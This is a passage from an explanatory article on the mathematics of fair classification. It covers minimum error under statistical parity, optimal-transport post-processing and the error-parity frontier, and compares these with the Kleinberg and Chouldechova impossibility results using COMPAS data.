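The first step of the lower bound's proof applies to each group separately, so with any number of groups, $e_a \ge |p_a-q|$. Give group $a$ a weight $w_a$, equal to 1 if all groups should count equally or to its share of the population if the aim is to minimize overall error. When the data determine the outcome, the smallest weighted error is

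$$\min_q \sum_a w_a\,|p_a-q|.$$

The best common rate $q$ is a weighted median of the base rates, meaning a value with at most half of the total weight on either side of it. For three equally weighted groups with base rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it is 0.5. The middle group then has no errors and the other two have error rates of 0.3, for a sum of 0.6. If the highest base rate rose to 0.95, the best common rate would still be 0.5. If one group has more than half the weight, the best common rate is that group's base rate, as with group 0 in the 90/10 population.

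The smallest error is harder to find when the outcome has more than two values. Suppose the employer assigns everyone to one of three jobs, and the records show which job suits each person. In group 0, 60% of people suit job 1 and 20% suit each of the others. In group 1, 60% suit job 2, and in group 2, 60% suit job 3, with the rest again split equally between the other two jobs. Statistical parity requires each job to receive the same share of every group. The median share across the groups is 20% for each job, so using the medians would leave 40% of people without a job.

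The shares therefore have to be chosen together. If $P_a$ is the distribution of outcomes in group $a$, the problem is to find the common distribution of decisions $Q$ that attains

$$\min_Q \sum_a w_a\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_a, Q).$$

Zhao and Gordon call this the TV-Barycenter problem. The barycenter, or center, is the distribution with the smallest total distance to the groups' distributions. The problem has no general formula, but it can be written as a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The linear program replaces each absolute difference $|P_a(y)-Q(y)|$ with a new variable $t_{a,y}$ that must be at least $P_a(y)-Q(y)$ and at least $Q(y)-P_a(y)$. Minimizing the weighted sum of the $t_{a,y}$ lowers each one to the absolute difference it replaces.

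In the three-job example, one solution sends a third of every group to each job. Each group then has an error rate of about 0.27, and the rates sum to 0.8. Applying the two-group bound to each pair of groups would show only that the sum is at least 0.6.

### When the data leave the outcome uncertain

An applicant's records rarely determine whether they are qualified. An applicant's score $s$ is the probability that they are qualified given all the classifier's inputs, including their group. Selecting them is a mistake with probability $1-s$, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability $s$. The Bayes classifier selects applicants with scores above 1/2.

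Xian, Yin and Zhao showed in 2023 that the smallest error under statistical parity is again the solution to a barycenter problem, with scores in place of outcomes and a different distance. This is the Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$, which comes from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution into another. A group's scores can be pictured as piles of earth along a line from 0 to 1. The work of moving earth is the amount moved times how far it moves, and $W_1$ between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other.

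A classifier moves every pile to one end of the line, to 1 for the people it selects and to 0 for the people it rejects. Moving someone from 0.7 to 1 covers a distance of 0.3, which is the probability that selecting them is a mistake. Moving them to 0 covers 0.7, the probability that rejecting them is one. The cost of the move is therefore the group's error rate. Write $R_a$ for the distribution of scores in group $a$, and $D_q$ for decisions that select a fraction $q$. The smallest error under parity is

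$$\min_q \sum_a w_a\, W_1(R_a, D_q).$$

If every score is 0 or 1, $W_1$ equals the total variation distance, and the result reduces to the earlier formula. With more than two outcomes, each person's score is a list of probabilities, and the possible decisions are the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The probability of a mistake is again half the sum of the absolute differences between the list and the corner chosen.

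The two-value score from the discussion of calibration gives 0.7 to 80 people in group 0 and 20 in group 1, and 0.2 to everyone else. The base rates are still 0.6 and 0.3. In this example, the employer has no better information than this score. The table compares the Bayes classifier with the best classifiers at three selection rates shared by both groups.

| Selection rates | Error, group 0 | Error, group 1 | Joint error | Overall error if 90% are in group 0 |
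|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (Bayes) | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.274 |
| 0.2 in both | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.490 |
| 0.5 in both | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| 0.8 in both | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.310 |

The smallest joint error under parity is 0.74, more than twice the lower bound of 0.3. A classifier can reach the bound only if everyone it selects from group 0 is certain to be qualified and everyone it rejects from group 1 is certain to be unqualified, and this score never provides that certainty. The common selection rate also matters more than it did with perfect records. Joint error is lowest at a rate of 0.2, because rejecting someone who scores 0.7 adds 0.4 to the expected number of errors, while selecting someone who scores 0.2 adds 0.6. Overall error in the 90/10 population is lowest at a rate of 0.8.

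Xian, Yin and Zhao's algorithm for finding the optimal classifier works on the output of an ordinary model, after training, in three steps.

1. Train a model without any fairness constraint to estimate each person's score, and collect the distribution of scores in each group.
2. Solve the barycenter problem for the best common distribution of decisions. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the common selection rate.
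3. Compute the cheapest transport from each group's scores to that distribution, and use it as the decision rule. A person gets the decision to which the transport moves their score. If it splits a pile between decisions, the rule draws lots in the same proportions.

For yes-or-no decisions, the optimal transport always sends the highest scores to 1, so the third step is equivalent to applying a separate threshold to each group. In the example with a common selection rate of 0.2, it selects everyone in group 1 who scores 0.7 and a random quarter of the people in group 0 with that score.

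The result is optimal if the scores are the true probabilities. With worse scores, the classifier will make more errors than necessary, but its selection rates will still match, apart from sampling error, because the algorithm sets them from the score distributions. Xian and Zhao (2024) point out in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing* that adjusting a finished model has a theoretical weakness. When the permitted models can't represent the true probabilities, it is possible to construct problems where building the constraint into training gives better results.

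### Total error and excess error

The lower bound applies to the total error of a fair classifier. Total error is the Bayes error plus the excess error, which is the error that the fairness constraint adds. People often misread the bound as a limit on the excess error. Total error and excess error are equal when the data determine the outcome, because the Bayes error is then 0. Otherwise they can be very different.

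Suppose everyone in group 0 has a 0.4 chance of a positive outcome and everyone in group 1 has a 0.2 chance. The base rates differ by 0.2, so the lower bound on joint error is 0.2. Every score is below 1/2, so the Bayes classifier rejects everybody. Its selection rates are both 0, so it satisfies statistical parity without being constrained to. Its joint error is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and requiring parity adds nothing to it.

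Parity can also reduce accuracy when the base rates are equal and the bound is 0. In group 0, let half the people score 0 and half score 1. In group 1, let 80% score 0.6 and 20% score 0.1. Both base rates are 0.5. The Bayes classifier selects 50% of group 0, with no errors, and 80% of group 1, with an error rate of 0.34. Rejecting another 30% of group 1 equalizes the rates with the least added error. Each of these people scores 0.6, so rejecting them raises the chance of a mistake from 0.4 to 0.6. Group 1's error rate rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. With groups of equal size, overall error rises from 0.17 to 0.20, an excess error of 0.03.

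The table collects the four examples, counting both groups equally.

| Example | Base-rate gap | Parity gap of the Bayes classifier | Bayes joint error | Smallest joint error under parity | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect records | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two-value score | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Everyone at 0.4 or 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Equal base rates | 0 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

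The excess joint error depends on the Bayes classifier's parity gap and the scores of the people whose decisions have to change. Reversing the Bayes decision for someone with score $s$ raises the chance of a mistake by $|2s-1|$, which is 0 when $s$ is 1/2 and 1 when $s$ is 0 or 1. Closing the gap requires reversing decisions for shares of the two groups that add up to the parity gap, so the excess can't exceed that gap. If the Bayes classifier already has equal selection rates, the excess is 0 no matter how far apart the base rates are.

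The first two rows of the table describe the same applicants with different amounts of information about them. Better records cut the smallest joint error under parity from 0.74 to 0.30, but they reduce an unconstrained employer's error even more, so the excess rises from 0.24 to 0.30. A developer who improves a model's data may therefore see the excess error under parity rise even as the fair classifier becomes more accurate.

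Optimal transport also gives a stronger lower bound than the base-rate gap. By the triangle inequality, the joint error under parity is at least $W_1(R_0,R_1)$, the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. This distance is never less than the base-rate gap, because moving scores by a given average distance can't change their mean by more than that. In the example with equal base rates, it is 0.40, which is exactly the smallest joint error.

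### What randomization contributes

Randomizing some of a classifier's decisions can improve accuracy under a fairness constraint, though it never does without one. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande) shows this with a small example of eight people, four in an advantaged group and four in a disadvantaged group. The four advantaged people all have the same features, and three of them have a positive outcome. Two of the disadvantaged people share one set of features, and one of these two has a positive outcome. The other two share a different set, and neither has a positive outcome.

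The advantaged people are identical, so a deterministic classifier must select all of them or none. Under statistical parity, it must then do the same with the disadvantaged group. Either way, the overall error is 1/2. A randomized classifier can select each advantaged person with probability 1/2 and always select the first two disadvantaged people. Both selection rates are then 1/2, and the overall error is 3/8. Since the Bayes error is 1/4, randomization halves the excess over it.

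The advantage comes from ties, because when scores vary continuously, a threshold can select any desired fraction of a group without a coin. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the optimal classifiers from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the statistical test that detects the most true signals for a given limit on false alarms. In fair classification, the limit is on the parity gap. Each selection changes both the expected error and the gap, and the optimal classifier puts its threshold where the change in one no longer justifies the change in the other. The main text of an earlier version of the paper (2024) assumes continuous scores. Its appendix drops this assumption and shows that when a noticeable share of people sit exactly on the threshold, the optimal classifier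 has to randomize among them, much as the Neyman-Pearson test does.

As Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge, a drawback of randomization is that the same person may get a different decision on a second try. An employer could prevent this by drawing once for each applicant and keeping the result, but two applicants with identical records could still get different decisions. An employer with continuous data could make the rule deterministic by breaking ties with an irrelevant detail, such as the last digits of a measurement, but this would not give rejected applicants a better reason for the decision.

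Randomization also matters for representations. Any classifier that reads a group-invariant representation satisfies parity, so it can't beat the optimal fair classifier on the original data. Agarwal and Deshpande construct randomized representations that allow a classifier to match that optimal classifier's error. For a single known task, the representation can be one bit, the decision of the optimal fair classifier. This bit has the same distribution in both groups, and a vendor who copies it gets the smallest error that parity allows, but could do little else with the representation.

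### What access to group membership contributes

Giving a classifier each applicant's group can't bring its joint error below the lower bound, but it can make the bound much easier to reach. The optimal classifiers described so far all use group membership, since they treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

Suppose the employer's records identify every qualified person but don't include anyone's group. A classifier can then differ only in the fraction $u$ of qualified people and the fraction $v$ of unqualified people it selects. The groups' selection rates are $0.6u+0.4v$ and $0.3u+0.7v$, which are equal only if $u=v$. Parity therefore requires selecting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Under that constraint, rejecting everyone gives the lowest joint error, 0.9. If the records also included group membership, the joint error could be as low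 as 0.3.

Most data lie between these extremes because other features hint at the group. For example, the records might also include a feature that indicates the right group for 80% of both qualified and unqualified people. The best classifier then rejects about 71% of the qualified people who look like members of group 0 and selects all other qualified people. It rejects about 34 of the 60 qualified applicants in group 0 and 4 of the 30 in group 1. The joint error is about 0.39, much closer to 0.3 than to 0.9. The employer would have selected the four rejected people in group 1 if it had known their group.

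Xian and Zhao treat all these cases with one linear program. Where group membership is missing, they use a model that predicts it from the other features. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups with population shares $w_0$ and $w_1$, the classifier that minimizes overall error under statistical parity selects a person with features $x$ if

$$s(x) \;>\; \frac12 + c\left(\frac{P(A=0\mid x)}{w_0}-\frac{P(A=1\mid x)}{w_1}\right),$$

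where $s(x)$ is the probability of a positive outcome given $x$ and the constant $c$ takes whatever value equalizes the selection rates. The second term is what Xian and Zhao call a fairness cost. The more likely someone is to belong to the group with the higher selection rate, the higher the score they need. Their derivation assumes that ties are negligible, and they propose slightly perturbing the loss function where this fails.

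If the classifier knows the group, the formula gives a threshold of $1/2+c/w_0$ for group 0 and $1/2-c/w_1$ for group 1. The average of the thresholds, weighted by population share, is always 1/2. For the two-value score and groups of equal size, the thresholds are 0.7 and 0.3, and a lottery decides who is selected among the people in group 0 who score exactly 0.7. In the 90/10 population, group 0's threshold rises only to 0.53, while group 1's falls to 0.2. The smaller group's threshold moves nine times as far because mistakes in that group have less effect on overall error.

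### The frontier between error and parity

An employer who can tolerate some difference in selection rates (a parity gap) has a range of options rather than a single optimum. The frontier is the curve that gives the smallest error for each parity gap.

With perfect records, the frontier coincides with the lower bound, so the smallest joint error is $0.3-\delta$ for a parity gap of $\delta$, up to $\delta = 0.3$. For the two-value score, it is $0.74-0.4\delta$, up to the Bayes classifier's gap of 0.6. Each percentage point by which the employer reduces the gap in this case adds 0.4 percentage points of joint error, because the people whose decisions change all score 0.7. With continuous scores, the frontier is a curve. The first decisions to change are for people with scores close to 1/2, who are nearly as likely to be qualified as not, so a small reduction in the gap adds almost no error.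 Joint error increases fastest during the last reductions.

Earlier work mostly described the end of this curve, where parity is exact, or traced the curve for one type of model. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, characterize the curve as a frontier over all possible decision rules, for any utility function of the decision-maker and for many measures of group fairness. The rules on the frontier are always deterministic thresholds on the probability of a positive outcome, set separately for each group. Randomization is unnecessary because the paper describes the features with a probability density. No method can get past the frontier, whether it changes the data, the training or the finished model's output. In one example, a training method with no access to the protected attribute still ends up applying group-specific thresholds.

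Under statistical parity, the optimal rule selects people above a threshold. Under some other fairness measures, the optimal rule selects people below a threshold, which critics call cherry-picking. Wilms and Heitz connect this to measures of how decisions affect people. For example, a treatment may help patients who have a disease and harm those who don't. If fairness requires lowering the average benefit in the better-off group, the optimal way to do so can be to treat patients who are less likely to be ill.

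Like the barycenter formula, the frontier requires only the distribution of scores in each group, not an accurate score for each individual. Wilms and Heitz see a use for this in discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether an employer could have met its goals with less inequality. If the employer's system lies on the frontier, no alternative based on the same information could have done so. But the answer depends on that information. A court using a frontier calculated from the two-value score would clear an employer with a joint error of 0.74 under parity, even if better records would have allowed 0.30.

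Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, extend the theory to decisions with more than two options when the classifier isn't given the person's group. Their optimal classifier adjusts each class's probability by a term that depends on the person's likely group, then picks the class with the highest result. It randomizes only among tied classes, and the proof doesn't assume that scores are continuous. Because this classifier is hard to learn from a finite sample, they also analyse a version that rewards some randomness in every decision. This version has an explicit formula and is easier to optimize, but it gives every class a positive probability for every person, including classes that the exact optimum would never choose for them.

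## How does this limit differ from the results of Kleinberg and Chouldechova?

Two earlier impossibility results also depend on unequal base rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a calibrated score generally can't give people with the same outcome the same average score in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions. Both results describe conflicts between fairness criteria that disappear if prediction is perfect. Zhao and Gordon's result describes a conflict between accuracy and a single criterion, statistical parity, which remains even then because a perfect classifier violates parity when base rates differ.

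### The COMPAS dispute

Both earlier results came out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants, and Northpointe, the company that sells the tool, denied it.

The percentages below follow from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which cover people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The positive outcome is a new arrest within two years. "Selected" people are those with a score of 5 or more, whom the reporters counted as higher risk, so being selected is bad for them, unlike in the hiring example.

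| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labeled higher risk (selection rate) | 59% | 35% |
| Labeled higher risk, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Labeled low risk, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those labeled higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |
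| Error rate | 36% | 33% |

ProPublica stressed the false positive rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe pointed out that the predictive values are similar for both groups, so the label means about the same for each. Flores and colleagues defended COMPAS on slightly different grounds in their rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. According to Chouldechova, they argued that calibration was the right test and verified that COMPAS passes it.

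Northpointe also objected that the reporters had set the cutoff too low. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that a higher cutoff makes the disparity worse. With a cutoff of 8, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be labeled high risk.

Some of these figures are probably inaccurate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a data-processing mistake raised the two-year rearrest rate in the dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which were the core of the accusation.

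The dispute interested researchers because neither side had made a serious arithmetic error. Kleinberg recalls in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* that he first hoped to fix the tool, but four groups of scholars, working separately, concluded that this was impossible.

### The same conflict in the 1970s

Researchers in educational and employment testing had reached a similar point more than 40 years earlier. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace that work to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether standardized tests discriminated. T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for one group, a criterion close to calibration. Robert Thorndike wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each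 group.

In 1971, Richard Darlington expressed fairness criteria in terms of the correlation each one allows between group membership and test score. Suppose the outcome has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test score.

| Criterion | Allowed correlation between group and score | If the test were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Thorndike's | 0.2 | 0.2 |
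| No link between group and score at a given outcome (close to separation) | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No link between group and score at all (statistical parity) | 0 | 0 |

Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria are incompatible unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with the group, the same two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found. His formulas also show how their result differs from Zhao and Gordon's. As the test improves, the values in the first three rows of the table converge on 0.2, the correlation between group and true outcome, while the value for statistical parity stays at 0. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the formulas for Cleary's criterion and the separation-like one hold only for normally distributed quantities.

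The testing researchers never agreed on a criterion. Work on quantitative definitions of test fairness largely stopped after 1976.

### Calibration against balance

Kleinberg and colleagues study scores that estimate each person's probability of a positive outcome. They require the score to be calibrated within each group. They also require people with a positive outcome to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people with a negative outcome. These two balance conditions are weaker than separation, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match.

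Their proof takes about two lines. In a group with base rate $p$, calibration means that a fraction $s$ of the people with score $s$ have a positive outcome, so the group's average score is $p$. Let $x$ be the average score of the people with a negative outcome and $y$ the average score of the people with a positive one. The group's average is also $(1-p)x+py$, and therefore

$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p.$$

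Balance means that $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, so one pair of numbers has to satisfy both groups' equations. In the running example these are

$$0.4x+0.6y=0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7x+0.3y=0.3,$$

or $y=1-\tfrac23x$ and $y=1-\tfrac73x$. The two lines have different slopes and meet only at $x=0$, $y=1$. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so an average of 0 means that every unqualified person scores 0, and an average of 1 means that every qualified person scores 1. That is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations describe the same line, and even a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all the conditions.

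The earlier two-value score, which gives applicants 0.7 or 0.2, is calibrated and imperfect, so it cannot satisfy balance. Qualified applicants average 0.67 in group 0 and 0.43 in group 1, and unqualified applicants average 0.50 and 0.24. Applicants in group 1 therefore score lower on average than applicants in group 0 with the same outcome.

Kleinberg and colleagues' proof does not depend on how the score is computed. They allow randomization and the use of group membership, and they note that the result applies equally to human decision-makers.

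Small violations of the conditions don't open up much room either. In the approximate version of the theorem, all the conditions hold to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Prediction must then be perfect, or the base rates equal, to within $f(\varepsilon)$, where the function $f$ goes to 0 as $\varepsilon$ does. If calibration is exact, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives an explicit form:

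$$(p_0-p_1)\big[1-(y_1-x_1)\big]=(1-p_0)(x_0-x_1)+p_0(y_0-y_1).$$

The bracket measures how far the score falls short of perfectly separating qualified from unqualified people in group 1. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two imbalances. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, if neither imbalance exceeds 0.03, the shortfall is at most 0.03/0.3 = 0.1, so qualified people must score at least 0.9 higher on average than unqualified people. Few real scores come close to that. If the base rates differed by only 0.03, the same tolerance would impose no constraint.

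### Predictive values against error rates

Chouldechova's result applies to decisions instead of scores, and it follows from counting the people a classifier selects. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. In a group with base rate $p$, a fraction $p(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ are correct selections and a fraction $(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$ are mistaken ones. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of mistaken to correct selections is $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

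$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the employer's classifier has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.25 in both groups. In group 0 the false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 28%. In group 1 the first factor is 3/7 instead of 1.5, so the rate is about 8%.

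The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS disparity could come from base rates alone. If both groups had the PPV (0.61) and FNR (37.4%) of the whole Broward County sample, the false positive rates would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates are 45% and 23%, so the difference in base rates could produce most of the gap.

ProPublica had replied to Northpointe's complaint about base rates with a measure that doesn't depend on them, the likelihood ratio $(1-\mathrm{FNR})/\mathrm{FPR}$, which is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. Rearranging the identity shows that the odds of rearrest among people labeled higher risk equal the group's overall odds of rearrest times this ratio. If the overall odds differ and the predictive values match, the likelihood ratios must differ too, so the difference between them reflects the same conflict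 and isn't separate evidence against the tool. The reporters also took the ratios to mean that a white defendant labeled higher risk is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with the same label, which contradicts their own predictive values of 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants.

Predictive parity, Chouldechova's term for equal predictive values at a cutoff, differs from calibration. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated and everyone above a cutoff of 0.5 scores either 0.6 or 0.9. If most of the people selected from one group score 0.9 and most of those selected from the other score 0.6, the groups' predictive values will differ. In the COMPAS data, calibration holds approximately, as does predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or higher.

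The theorem has one exception besides equal base rates and perfect prediction. A classifier that never selects an unqualified person has a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups. If it also misses half of the qualified people in each group, the false negative rates are equal too. Zhao and Gordon restate the theorem to rule this case out by requiring rejections, as well as selections, to be equally reliable in both groups. In this example, rejections are less reliable in group 0, where 30 of the 70 people rejected are qualified, compared with 15 of the 85 in group 1.

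Chouldechova shows how a difference in false positive rates can lead to a difference in punishment. If a court added 12 months to the sentence of everyone labeled higher-risk, the average difference between the groups, among defendants who would not reoffend, would be 12 months times the difference in false positive rates. On the Broward County figures, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend.

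Equalizing the error rates moves the disparity to another measure. ProPublica reported that when Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores to be wrong equally often for both groups, predictions were still correct for 59% of white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% correct for Black defendants. Berk and colleagues show the reverse with invented parole figures. After they adjust the predictions so that a forecast of success is equally reliable for men and women, the algorithm misses 20% of the men who fail on parole and 40% of the women who do.

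### Why every pair of criteria conflicts

When groups have different base rates, any two of statistical parity, separation and calibration conflict. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan identified these incompatibilities in their textbook, and Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) give short proofs for scores in *The Pokémon Theorem*.

A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, while statistical parity requires the averages to be equal across groups. When base rates differ, no score can satisfy both, regardless of its accuracy.

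**Statistical parity and separation.** Under separation, both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate. A group's selection rate is $p\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$, so the difference between the groups' selection rates is

$$q_0-q_1=(p_0-p_1)(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

Parity then requires the classifier to select qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless. The imperfect classifier from the first example has rates of 0.8 and 0.1, so its parity gap is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.21.

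Kleinberg and colleagues found that separation and calibration conflict unless the score is perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the conflict remains under sufficiency, a weaker form of calibration in which the same score must correspond to the same probability in both groups but need not equal that probability.

An employer with perfect records who wants separation as well as parity therefore has a lowest joint error of 0.9, three times Zhao and Gordon's bound. This is the same minimum as for the earlier employer, whose records left out group membership.

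Separation of a score is really a large collection of requirements, since the error rates have to match at every possible cutoff. Someone who checks only some of them learns something, but perhaps less than one would expect. Matsui Smola and Smola consider a calibrated score that satisfies the $m$ most informative of these requirements. They prove that the average distance between score and outcome, in each group, is at most

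$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m+1}\;|p_0-p_1|}.$$

With a base-rate gap of 0.3, this guarantees an average distance of 0.1 or less only once there are about 1,100 requirements. The approximate conflict is real, but a score that passes a few checks can still be far from perfect.

### A conflict between criteria and a conflict with accuracy

The table compares the three theorems. All three assume that base rates differ, and none depends on the method that produces the predictions.

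| Result | Applies to | What conflicts | What escapes remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Scores | Calibration and balance | Perfect prediction |
| Chouldechova | Yes-or-no decisions | Equal predictive values and equal error rates of both kinds | Perfect prediction, or no false positives |
| Zhao and Gordon | Yes-or-no decisions | Statistical parity and low joint error | None under exact parity; a parity gap lowers the bound |

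Kleinberg et al. and Chouldechova prove that certain combinations of fairness criteria are unattainable. Statistical parity is always attainable, since an employer can reject everyone. People had long known that parity rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ, and Zhao and Gordon's theorem puts a minimum on the resulting errors.

The difference matters most when someone proposes to collect better data. In the next table, the employer's classifier gets more accurate with each row, while its PPV and FNR each stay equal across the groups.

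| PPV and FNR in both groups | False positive rates | Difference | Selection rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.25 | 0.281 and 0.080 | 0.201 | 0.563 and 0.281 | 0.281 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.075 and 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.600 and 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.600 and 0.300 | 0.300 |

As the data improve, the difference in false positive rates shrinks to zero, while the parity gap (the difference in selection rates) grows slightly until it equals the base-rate gap. Improving the model is therefore a reasonable response to the complaint about COMPAS's false positives, at least in principle, but it would not make selection rates equal.

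The COMPAS dispute had little to do with parity. Chouldechova sets the criterion aside because she finds it hard to justify in predicting reoffending, though she considers it well suited to hiring or admissions. If COMPAS did satisfy parity on the Broward County data, its joint error would have to be at least 0.12, the base-rate gap. Its actual joint error is 0.69, so the bound would not have been the main limit on its accuracy. Its parity gap is 0.24, so its labels differ between the groups by twice as much as the recorded rearrest rates do.

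### Calibration with one equal error rate

The impossibility results leave open how much of calibration and balance can be achieved together. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) keeps calibration and gives up part of balance. In the notation above, it requires $x$, $y$ or some weighted combination of the errors to be the same in both groups, but doesn't require both $x$ and $y$ to match.

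Their method leaves the group with the worse score alone and makes the other group's score worse until the two match. It withholds information by replacing the predictions for a randomly chosen fraction of the better-served group with that group's base rate. The predictions stay calibrated because people chosen at random have positive outcomes at that rate.

Suppose the employer has a sharper calibrated score with only the values 0.9 and 0.1. Unqualified people then have an average score of 0.225 in group 0 and 0.129 in group 1. To raise the group 1 average to 0.225, the employer has to replace the scores of about 56% of group 1 with 0.3. This lowers the average for qualified people in group 1 from 0.70 to 0.475, while in group 0 it stays at 0.85. Equalizing the error for unqualified people therefore increases the difference in error for qualified people from 0.15 to 0.375.

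Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated alternative does better than their solution if the original scores can't be improved. They are still unhappy with it, because it helps nobody and makes consequential decisions depend on chance. They also prove that equalizing a second, distinct combination of errors would again require perfect prediction.

Even the single condition may be impossible to meet, because a calibrated score can be degraded only until everyone in the group receives the base rate. With the two-value score of 0.7 and 0.2, unqualified people in group 0 average 0.50, but giving everyone in group 1 a score of 0.3 raises the average for unqualified people there only to 0.30. Pleiss and colleagues encountered this problem with COMPAS when they tried to equalize the average scores of people who did not reoffend. On the Adult income data, they could equalize the average error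 for high earners between men and women, but this widened the difference among low earners. The adjustment did little harm only on a heart disease dataset, where a weighted sum of the two errors was already similar for middle-aged and older patients.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates in the decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a way to keep more of both calibration and equal error rates. The impossibility theorems apply both criteria to the same output. A court or lender often has two outputs, a score and a decision based on whether the score passes a cutoff, so one can require the score to be calibrated and the decision to have equal error rates.

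The imperfect classifier from the first example, which satisfies separation, shows how this works. Give each applicant a new score equal to the fraction of qualified people among those in the same group who received the same decision:

| | Score if selected | Score if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 48/52 = 0.92 | 12/48 = 0.25 |
| Group 1 | 24/31 = 0.77 | 6/69 = 0.09 |

These scores are calibrated by construction. An employer who selects everyone above 0.5, without looking at the group, reproduces the classifier's decisions and so gets equal error rates of both kinds. This violates neither theorem, because balance fails (the average score of qualified people is 0.79 in group 0 and 0.64 in group 1) and the predictive values are unequal (92% and 77%).

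The construction works for any classifier with equal error rates if, in each group, the fraction of qualified people is at least the cutoff among those selected and below it among those rejected. Reich and Vijaykumar turn this into a test of the available data. For base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 and a cutoff of 0.5, the data must allow the employer to select at least 47% of the qualified people in each group while selecting 20% of the unqualified ones. The two-value score is too crude to pass, because at that false positive rate the employer can select only 31% of the qualified people in group 0. More informative features make the condition easier to meet.

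COMPAS passes the test, and with a cutoff of 0.54, Reich and Vijaykumar adjusted its scores so that they stayed calibrated while the high- and low-risk labels had equal error rates for Black and white defendants. Pleiss and colleagues had failed on COMPAS because they required equal average scores, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar required equal error rates only for decisions at one cutoff.

In a simulated lending example with survey data, Reich and Vijaykumar equalized the share of creditworthy people who get a loan between those with more and less education. The share went from 79.5% in the more educated group and 66.1% in the less educated group to 72.7% in both. The lender's loss, in the paper's units, rose from 0.517 to 0.532, and keeping the score calibrated did not raise it further. Leaving out sensitive features, a common alternative, gave a loss of 0.591 and lower approval rates for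 creditworthy people in both groups.

The main weakness is the reliance on a known cutoff. If another employer used the scores in the table with a cutoff of 0.85, it would select nobody from group 1. Reich and Vijaykumar can protect against a range of cutoffs, but this requires better data and makes the scores less accurate. The adjustment may also have to randomize some people's scores.

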